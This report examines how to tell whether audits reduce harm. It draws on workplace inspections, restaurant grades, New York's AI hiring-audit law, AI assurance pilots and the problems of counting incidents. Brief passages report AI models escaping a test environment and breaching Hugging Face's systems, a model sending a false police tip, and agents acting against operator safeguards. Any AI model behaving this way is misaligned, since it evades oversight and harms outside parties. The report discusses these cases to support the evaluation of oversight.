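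The researchers also looked for economic damage. In testimony to Congress on the study, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4 per cent of inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6 per cent of the others. Inspections had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll or sales. The estimates for employment and payroll are precise enough to rule out falls of more than about 2 per cent. The estimate for sales is much less precise, with a confidence interval from −8.4 to +8.8 per cent, so a substantial loss remains possible.

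The study was not quite a randomised trial, though Levine called it one. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA picked firms, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of these may have been firms that Cal/OSHA had picked but never inspected. For this reason CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for rating research, classed the evidence as "moderate". The matching does look good, since injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

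A later study of the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), used the full list of workplaces with the highest injury rates, which OSHA compiled each year. Local offices that could not inspect all of them entered the number they could manage, and software picked that many at random, according to the online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The shortage of inspectors therefore created a large, unplanned experiment.

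*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports on a trial of 13,251 workplaces. Those picked for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of them, so an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 per cent (3 ÷ 0.8). The result fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

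Even 4 per cent is probably too low, because over the next three years OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that were not picked. Dividing 3 per cent by the difference between the two inspection rates (0.80 − 0.24) gives about 5 per cent. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), covers one more year and reports a larger effect of 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Arnold Ventures' lower figures are the more cautious guide because they come from the analysis the researchers specified in advance.

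*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) studied the same federal programme with a different method, comparing workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list with workplaces just below it. Inspections reduced one measure of injuries, which includes those that led to time off or restricted work, by 20 per cent in the following year. There was no detected effect in later years or on other injury measures. The result also applies only to workplaces near the cutoff. Together, these studies make it likely that inspections prevent injuries, but the size of the reduction is not predictable.

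### Where to send inspectors

OSHA usually gave priority to workplaces with the worst past records, but these are not necessarily where an inspection prevents the most injuries. In a hypothetical example, factory A has 50 injuries a year and an inspection would prevent 2 per cent of them, while factory B has 20 and an inspection would prevent 20 per cent. Inspecting B would prevent four injuries a year, compared with one at A.

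Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate these differences. They fitted models to half of the workplaces in OSHA's lottery, then used the other half to check how many injuries inspections had prevented at the kinds of workplace the models ranked highest. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to help most. Inspecting those where the most injuries were likely to happen next would have prevented nearly as many. These estimates come from data on past inspections, not from a trial of the new targeting. The researchers acknowledge in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that such models can be hard to explain and may raise concerns about fairness.

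There are too few AI developers to supply enough data for models like these, but the principle still applies to how auditors spend their time. If a developer already tests carefully for biological risks but neglects the security of its model weights, another week on the biological tests may achieve very little, even if biological attacks are the greater danger.

### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

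In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and admissions for food poisoning with those for other digestive illnesses.

Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the finding was published, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates the researchers identified. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading scheme in and around Seattle, but they found that admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent effect would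 be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles result to see why the effect had been so clear there.

Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. They also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, as if those counties had introduced grades too, they found almost the same benefit.

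Part of the problem was the comparison group, since the outbreak had affected the south much more than the rest of the state. The original calculation also left something out. Let F be admissions for food poisoning, D admissions for other digestive illnesses, and Δ the change after the grades began. The full comparison is

(ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere).

Jin and Leslie assumed in their model that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With one period before the grades and one after, their estimate is therefore the change in food poisoning in Los Angeles minus the change in other digestive illnesses there. Suppose that food poisoning fell by 20 per cent both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties, while other digestive illnesses did not change in either place. Subtracting the same difference for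 the neighbouring counties would give an effect of zero, but the model gives a 20 per cent fall. When Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group and allowed the two trends to differ there, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But they agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is the simpler explanation, because a spillover cannot explain why admissions started falling years before the grades were introduced.

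These results don't prove that the grades were useless. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so a short study can easily find an effect that isn't there. Better designs had too little statistical power to detect even a substantial benefit. The reanalysis did not challenge Jin and Leslie's finding that inspection scores improved, so restaurants may have become cleaner without a measurable fall in illness.

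Evaluators could misread AI incident counts in the same way. If one widely copied attack caused most of the harm in 2027 and developers then blocked it, incidents would fall in 2028 whether or not audits helped. To tell whether audits helped, an evaluator would need several years of earlier data and a comparison group exposed to the same attack.

### What carries over to AI

The table compares these schemes with the audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028.

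| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Check on accuracy | After a bad report | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Little in practice | Regulator rarely used the reports | Pollution readings |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment, central pool | Backchecks of 20% of readings | Severe penalties, mostly for the worst polluters | Pollution readings |
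| US workplace inspections | Government | Employers can appeal fines | Citation and usually a fine | Injuries |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | County | Unclear | Poor grade, visible to customers if posted | Hospital admissions |
| Illinois AI audits | Developer | No backchecks | Published summary, possible lawsuit | Rare incidents, few agreed measures |

On the choice and payment of the auditor, Illinois looks most like Gujarat's old system. Reputation may restrain AI auditors more than it did Gujarat's, because there are so few of them and a serious mistake would be widely known. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to be accurate, but they point out that this has not been enough in the United States. (American auditors of public companies have had an outside overseer since 2002.)

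A central pool would be easy to copy. For example, each developer could pay a fee into it, and the state could pay the auditors from it. Random assignment would be harder, because qualified auditors are scarce and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. An auditor with a guaranteed three-year assignment would have less to fear from the developer, at least until the last year.

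Backchecks suit some parts of an AI audit well. A second team could confirm that a developer ran a promised test, or repeat the test on a saved copy of the same model. This is easier in one respect than in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution could change between the two visits. But no instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and two competent auditors may disagree. If their pay depended on matching the second team, auditors might report what they expected that team to say instead of what they believed.

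Accurate reports also need consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories could lose their electricity, while the fines in Illinois are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Bad publicity or lost customers might matter more to a developer than the fine, but nobody has yet measured how developers respond to a bad audit.

The largest difference between AI and these fields is in measuring harm. Researchers in Gujarat could compare a water sample with a legal limit, and those in America could count injuries at thousands of workplaces. Neither method works for a catastrophe that may never happen. Even where AI incidents are common enough to count, audits may change how many of them companies report. Levine described the same problem with the injury logs that OSHA requires employers to keep. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping,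 and reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. The California study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, because inspections gave employers no new reason to change how they recorded those. An evaluation of AI audits would need a similar source that neither the developer nor its auditor controls, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

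## What have the first AI audit laws and assurance pilots shown?

The first AI audit laws and pilots show that audits can be done and that many are weak, but not whether they reduce harm. New York City has the longest record, having required employers to get independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Few employers appear to have published an audit, and the published ones have serious gaps. State auditors also found many possible violations that the city's regulator had missed. Smaller trials elsewhere tested AI assurance on organisations that agreed to take part, and had no comparison group.

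### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that score or sort applicants for jobs or promotions. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but enforcement began on 5 July, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

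The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 60 of 120 men and 36 of 90 women, the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though it might still face a lawsuit under federal law.

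The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software even though only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found that 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

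This does not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that the law does not cover. It may be waiting for an auditor, or it may have an unflattering audit that it decided not to post. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If the law covered N of the 391 employers, including all 18 that posted audits, the compliance rate was

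18 ÷ N,

where N could be anything from 18 to 391. The rate could therefore be anything from 5 to 100 per cent. Even the 18 is uncertain, because some employers may post audits that they do not need. One published its audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

The 5 per cent figure is also a poor estimate for New York employers in general. Wright and colleagues drew their sample from a list of 511 employers, built mainly from those that hire Cornell University graduates. They had added employers already known to have posted audits, including 14 they found in the law's first month. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, so a sample chosen without knowing who had posted audits would probably have contained fewer audits.

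Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Illinois avoids part of this problem because its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on how a company describes its own decisions. A regulator needs a list of who is covered to calculate its compliance rate, and New York does not have one.

### What the published audits leave out

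Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers may have good reason to do this, because a low ratio could help someone sue them under federal law, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine.

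Selective publication can produce this contrast even if every audit is honest. Suppose 60 of 100 tools pass the four-fifths rule and 40 fail, and employers publish 30 per cent of the passes and 5 per cent of the failures. The public sees 18 passes and two failures, an apparent pass rate of 90 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, which was every audit they could find up to early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result is less flattering than the earlier count but need not contradict it, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough. It also shows that employers do not hide every bad result.

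The larger problem was the data. Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out about equal for every group, however biased the tool is. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit can include little or no data from the employer that posts it.

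In addition, 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If everyone in x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

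In the earlier example, the tool selected 36 of 90 women. If another 30 applicants did not give their sex and all were women, the selection rate for women would be between 30 per cent (36 ÷ 120) and 55 per cent (66 ÷ 120). The men's rate was 50 per cent, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1, although the audit reported 0.8.

Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent. Either way, readers of these audits often cannot tell whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule.

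An accurate ratio can also miss discrimination if it covers the wrong step. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5 per cent of registered job seekers and 49.8 per cent of those hired. That works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93. But when the researchers examined the stages in between, the ratio for getting onto a shortlist was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. They argue that an audit of the New York type would have missed these gaps. Barcelona's agency is not subject to the New York law, so this is an illustration of what such an audit can overlook, not a measurement of what it has overlooked. (The same study describes all 391 employers in the student search as "covered" by Local Law 144, which is exactly what nobody knows.)

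### The state's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review on 2 December 2025 of the city's enforcement over the two years from July 2023. Hoodline (2026) reported that the DCWP had relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. The low number may reflect complaints failing to reach the DCWP rather than employers obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with complaints of their own, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the DCWP, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

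The state auditors also repeated some of the DCWP's work, as a backcheck would. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and data. If all 17 were real and included the one the DCWP had found, the DCWP had caught about 6 per cent of them. That figure is uncertain because the DCWP declined to investigate all the potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real.

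Both counts leave out the companies most likely to be breaking the law. The 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. A company that had ignored the law altogether could not have been among them. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

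The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints better, to use the technical experts in another city department and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, so the lack of evidence is a very weak reason to believe that employers were complying.

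Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law-firm note from November, describes a new commissioner with a bigger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. If employers then post more audits, that will be evidence that enforcement affects paperwork, but they could do so without changing whom they hire.

### Why nobody knows whether discrimination fell

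The law was meant to make hiring fairer by letting applicants avoid biased tools and pushing employers towards better ones. The student search counted documents, and the Comptroller examined how the city handled complaints and reviewed audits. Neither measured what happened to applicants or compared it with what would have happened without the law.

The published ratios cannot fill the gap. Employers choose which ones to publish, and the city keeps no central archive. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had for 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and others had reused data from the same period as the earlier report. Even a complete set would start after the law took effect, so it could not show what the tools were like before.

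The audits also cover only the software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the law. That change could help or hurt applicants. Suppose the tool selected 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and the recruiters who replaced it select 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. The impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so women are worse off even though one fewer biased tool is in use. No law requires employers to publish the same figures for their human recruiters.

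To estimate the law's effect on discrimination, a researcher would need hiring results from before and after July 2023 for employers in New York and similar employers elsewhere. Wright and colleagues concluded that, as things stood, researchers could not know whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination.

### Pilots in Singapore and elsewhere

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator launched the voluntary Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair decided which risks mattered for the application and how to test for them. The pilot produced case studies and practical lessons, for example that testers should be careful when they use one AI model to grade another's answers. In July 2025 it became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance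 Sandbox.

This was a sensible way to learn how to test AI products, but it was not designed to show whether testing makes them safer. The participants were willing, and there was no comparison group of similar, untested applications. If a tester found a fault and the organisation fixed it, the case study could describe the repair but not show whether the organisation would have found the fault anyway. Different testers also did not examine the same application independently, so the results do not show how often testers missed faults.

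A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University has similar limits on a smaller scale. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure intended for outside assessors to use on any AI system. It includes a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a rubric for grading each stage of the work and a template for the final report. The researchers applied it to a tool that labels business documents at a large company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, then asked six experts for their opinion.

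Kim and colleagues reported early evidence that the procedure was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. The team that designed it also carried out both trials, so other assessors might find it harder to use or identify different problems. The experts judged how useful it seemed but did not repeat the assessments. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using a procedure and getting its intended results, and write that most existing approaches lack evidence of either usability or effectiveness. Their own trials do not establish such a link, and they say that more evidence is needed, including large studies that follow systems over time.

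Regulatory sandboxes could in principle provide some of that evidence. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Financial regulators developed the idea, and the European Union's AI Act applies it to AI. A regulator might examine a recruitment tool with its developer and have the developer correct a bias before employers use it.

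No evaluation of an AI sandbox appears to have measured harm. Financial sandboxes are older, but the best-known study of them measured investment. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered Britain's sandbox went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital. Investors may value a regulator's attention because it makes a product safer, or only because it makes approval more likely, and the amount they invest does not show which. Regulators also choose which companies to admit, so the success of products from a sandbox may partly reflect that choice. A study of harm would have to follow products after they left the sandbox and compare them with similar products that never entered.

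### What assessments of frontier developers lack

None of these schemes examined how a leading AI developer manages catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes how outside auditors could do so. Its many contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal.

Most outside assessments, they write, rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Assessors may therefore not know exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it left out bad results. Developers who give outsiders more access usually do so under a private contract, and can influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Assessments also tend to concentrate on a single model, so they can miss weak security, poor decision-making or the risks of a model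 that the company uses only internally. Because AI systems change often, a conclusion can be out of date within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the organisation. Level 4 would allow auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

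The levels would make pilots easier to interpret. If a pilot used Level 2 audits but the later mandate required only Level 1, legislators would know that the pilot's results might not apply to the mandate. A higher level means that the auditor's conclusions are more reliable, but it doesn't mean that the company is safer.

Brundage and colleagues argue from the experience of other industries that such audits would improve safety, but they have not tested this on AI developers. They recommend two measures that would help with accuracy. One is independent checking of the quality of audits and auditors, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. The other is a body with the power to discipline auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. They also want leading companies to take part in early pilots of Levels 3 and 4. Those pilots could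 show whether deeper access lets auditors find more, provided a second team examined the same company with less access.

In the table below, "yes" means that the evidence answers the question, whether or not the answer is encouraging.

| Scheme and evidence | Who took part | What was measured | Was the audit done? | Was it accurate? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, student search | 391 employers, an unknown number of them covered | Audits and notices posted online | Partly | No | No |
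| Local Law 144, review of published audits | 31 organisations that had posted audits | Data, methods and impact ratios | Partly | Partly | No |
| Local Law 144, state review of enforcement | The city's regulator, and 32 companies with published audits | Handling of complaints, and possible violations the city missed | Partly | Partly | No |
| Singapore pilot | 17 willing organisations and 16 testing firms | Test results and lessons about testing | Yes | No | No |
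| Carnegie Mellon prototype | Two organisations and six experts | Problems found and experts' opinions | Yes | Weak evidence | No |
| AI sandboxes | Companies that regulators admit | No known study of harm | Varies | No | No |
| Frontier auditing proposal | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No | No | No |

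## Which harms can an evaluation count, and what can stand in for the rest?

An evaluation can count AI harms that happen often and leave records, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, though the count can mislead if audits change how much of the harm people report. It cannot count catastrophes, because there may be none during the study with or without audits. Security incidents and injuries are usually too rare at any one company, and too unevenly reported, for a count to show whether audits work. For harms that can't be usefully counted, an evaluator needs a surrogate outcome, something measurable that stands in for the harm.

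### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | How often it occurs | Can investigators trace it to an AI system? | Usable data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials and biased decisions | Often, where software makes many decisions | Usually, if the organisation keeps records | Appeals, complaints, repeated decisions, test applications | Many victims do not know that software was involved |
| Security incidents | Occasionally | Often, from computer logs | Incident reports, breach notices, insurance claims | Companies miss some and need not report others |
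| Injuries | Rarely for any one user | Often disputed | Hospital records, lawsuits, insurance claims | Records seldom mention AI, and lawsuits are slow |
| Catastrophes | Perhaps never during a study | Probably, but too late | Near misses, outside testing | Nothing to count |

A bank or benefits agency may make thousands of automated decisions a year, so even a small change in its error rate is measurable. Complaints and appeals are a poor way to measure it, because people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and think an appeal is worth the effort. New York's regulator received just two complaints about hiring tools in two years. An evaluator can instead randomly sample decisions from organisations with and without audits, and ask experts to decide each case again without knowing which group it came from. To look for bias, researchers can submit pairs of invented applications that differ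 only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex.

Security incidents leave better records, but American law requires companies to disclose only some of them. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

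An evaluator who relies on mandatory reports can miss even a serious break-in. In July 2026, in one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. California officials said that this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did tell the European Union's AI regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law made this incident reportable but may not cover similar ones in future.

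Injuries are harder to trace. A hospital records an overdose, but probably not the chatbot conversation that came before it. Lawsuits contain more detail, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, points out that many end in private settlements and others take months or years. The same paper warns that AI agents often give plausible but wrong answers while appearing to work normally. Harms that develop slowly are the most likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

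### Incident databases and reporting duties in 2026

The two main public databases of AI incidents differ greatly in size. The OECD uses language models to search the news and has catalogued over 17,000 incidents, while the AI Incident Database relies on contributions from the public and has over 1,600 reports (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*). The gap reflects how the databases collect and define incidents more than how much harm AI causes.

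Both depend heavily on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. It linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. This doesn't show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because they also have an enormous number of users and attract a lot of press.

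Official reports should eventually be more consistent, but the legal definitions leave out most AI harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious damage to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies must report the disruption within two days, a death within ten, and the rest within 15. California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these rules in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and find that most policy definitions require harm to have already happened.

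Researchers may not see the reports. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The EU has moved its main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The delay helps evaluators by giving them another year to take measurements before the rules apply, though Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time.

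In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance that covers more than realised harm. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also asks companies to share near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Because reporting is voluntary, a company with few reports may have had few of these events or may have chosen not to disclose them.

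### Why better oversight can make reported harm rise

An incident enters the figures only if somebody notices it and reports it, so

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected and reported.

Suppose a group of companies has 100 incidents in the year before audits begin, and detects and reports 40 per cent of them. Audits then reduce the number of incidents to 80, but also lead the companies to keep better logs and train staff to speak up, so the share reported rises to 70 per cent. Reports go from 100 × 0.4 = 40 to 80 × 0.7 = 56, a rise of 40 per cent, even though incidents have fallen by 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the reports could conclude that the audits had made things worse.

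Incident detection could improve a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An audit could therefore raise the count noticeably just by encouraging staff to report what they saw. Recorded workplace injuries rose in the same way when American factories began keeping more honest logs after large fines.

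Reports can also fall while harm rises. A frank report may help the next company avoid a failure, but Hoefer points out that it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the reporting company knew and when. If a harsh regime made companies more secretive, the actual number of incidents might rise from 100 to 120 while the share reported fell from 40 to 25 per cent, so reports would fall from 40 to 30. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbour" rules that reward early and candid reports. These would make the data more complete but make the totals before and after the change hard to compare.

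Mengesha and colleagues split the true number of incidents further, into the amount of use and the harm per use. They recommend studying trends, because a constant bias does not distort a trend. If companies report 40 per cent of incidents in both years, a fall from 100 incidents to 80 appears as a fall from 40 to 32, which is still 20 per cent. But an audit regime is likely to change the share reported, and only at the audited companies, so a comparison group does not remove this error.

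A single disclosure can also greatly increase a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite entries covering many people, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. These counts don't show that the problem grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

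Late detection is a smaller problem, but it can shift incidents from one period to another. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. A study that stopped counting in August would have missed it. Evaluators should date incidents by when they happened and wait several months before closing the count. Otherwise, if audits speed up detection, the audited companies' figures will be more complete than everyone else's.

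### Measuring harm separately from the audit

The remedy is to measure harm the same way at audited and unaudited companies, using a source that the audit does not affect, such as insurance claims, hospital records or reports from companies whose systems are breached. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents partly from the companies that rogue agents had breached. Evaluators can also open ordinary customer accounts and send the same secret set of dangerous requests to every company's products each month. The requests would have to look like normal use so that the models did not detect the test.

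An independent source can be useful even if it is incomplete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Evaluators can do the same with two lists of incidents. In the example above, suppose that insurers receive claims for 30 incidents in the year after audits begin, and that 21 of those are also among the companies' 56 reports. The companies seem to have reported 21 ÷ 30 = 70 per cent of incidents, so the true total is about 56 ÷ 0.7 = 80. If 12 of 30 claims from the year before matched the 40 reports made then, the share was 40 per cent and the total about 100. The estimated number of incidents therefore fell from 100 to 80, even though the number of reports rose from 40 to 56.

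This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Large incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the companies' reporting look more complete than it is and the estimated total too low. An evaluator can reduce the error by estimating large and small incidents separately.

Social media can reveal harms that neither companies nor journalists record. Rowe and colleagues, a team from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about AI harms. When two researchers checked flagged posts, 70 per cent were about AI harms. The posts include fears as well as events, and Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than people in general. Such data could give early warning of a new problem, but it would be a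 weak measure of an audit law's effect because publicity about the law could prompt people to post.

### How many incidents a study needs

Even if every incident is reported, evaluators comparing two groups of equal size, one audited and one not, still need enough incidents to tell a real difference from chance. Let μ be the expected number of incidents in the unaudited group and rμ the expected number in the audited group, where r is the ratio of the two rates. A 30 per cent fall means r = 0.7.

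If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of a count has a variance of about 1 divided by the expected count. The logarithm of the ratio between the two groups therefore has a variance of about

1/μ + 1/(rμ) = (1 + 1/r)/μ.

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level calls a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For statistical power of 80 per cent, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. The square of that is 7.85 (before rounding), so the study needs (ln r)² = 7.85 × (1 + 1/r)/μ, which rearranges to

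μ = 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)².

For a 30 per cent fall, this gives 7.85 × 2.43 ÷ 0.127, or about 150 incidents in the comparison group. With three developers in each group and two incidents per developer per year, the comparison group has six incidents a year, so the study takes 25 years. The table shows how the study's length changes with the size of the effect and the number of developers.

| Fall in incidents | Incidents needed in comparison group | Years with 3 companies per group | Years with 100 companies per group |
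|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,493 | 249 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 355 | 59 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 150 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 49 | 8 | 0.25 |

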